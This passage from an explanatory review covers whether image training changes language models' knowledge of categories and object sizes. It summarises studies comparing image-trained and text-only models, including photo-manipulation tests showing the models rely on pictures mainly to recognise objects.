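Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, found a different pattern for knowledge of categories, such as that a crow is a bird. Image-trained models often did better than their text-only originals on written questions that needed this knowledge. Further tests showed no significant difference in the knowledge itself, but the image-trained models were better at using it. If size works the same way, image training could raise a model's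 score on size questions without teaching it any new sizes. The results on rivers and buildings suggest that text-only models store sizes that they fail to use.

### Estimating a size with the picture in view

A picture might still help a model that can look at it while answering. Meivar and colleagues tested this with 12 open image-trained models. On the household objects, the best two scored 30.8% with the photographs, below the 36.9% that ChatGPT 5.5 scored without them. On a second set, with nine kinds of object such as chairs, shoes and laptops, the best open model did better with the picture (43.6%) than ChatGPT did without it (32.4%).

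The researchers then altered the photographs to find out what the models were using. When they showed a different object from the one in the question, accuracy fell clearly in 8 of the 12 models, by up to 20 points. Distorting the perspective of the whole scene made little difference. The models seem to use a photograph mainly to recognise the object, then estimate its size largely from what they have learned about objects of that kind.
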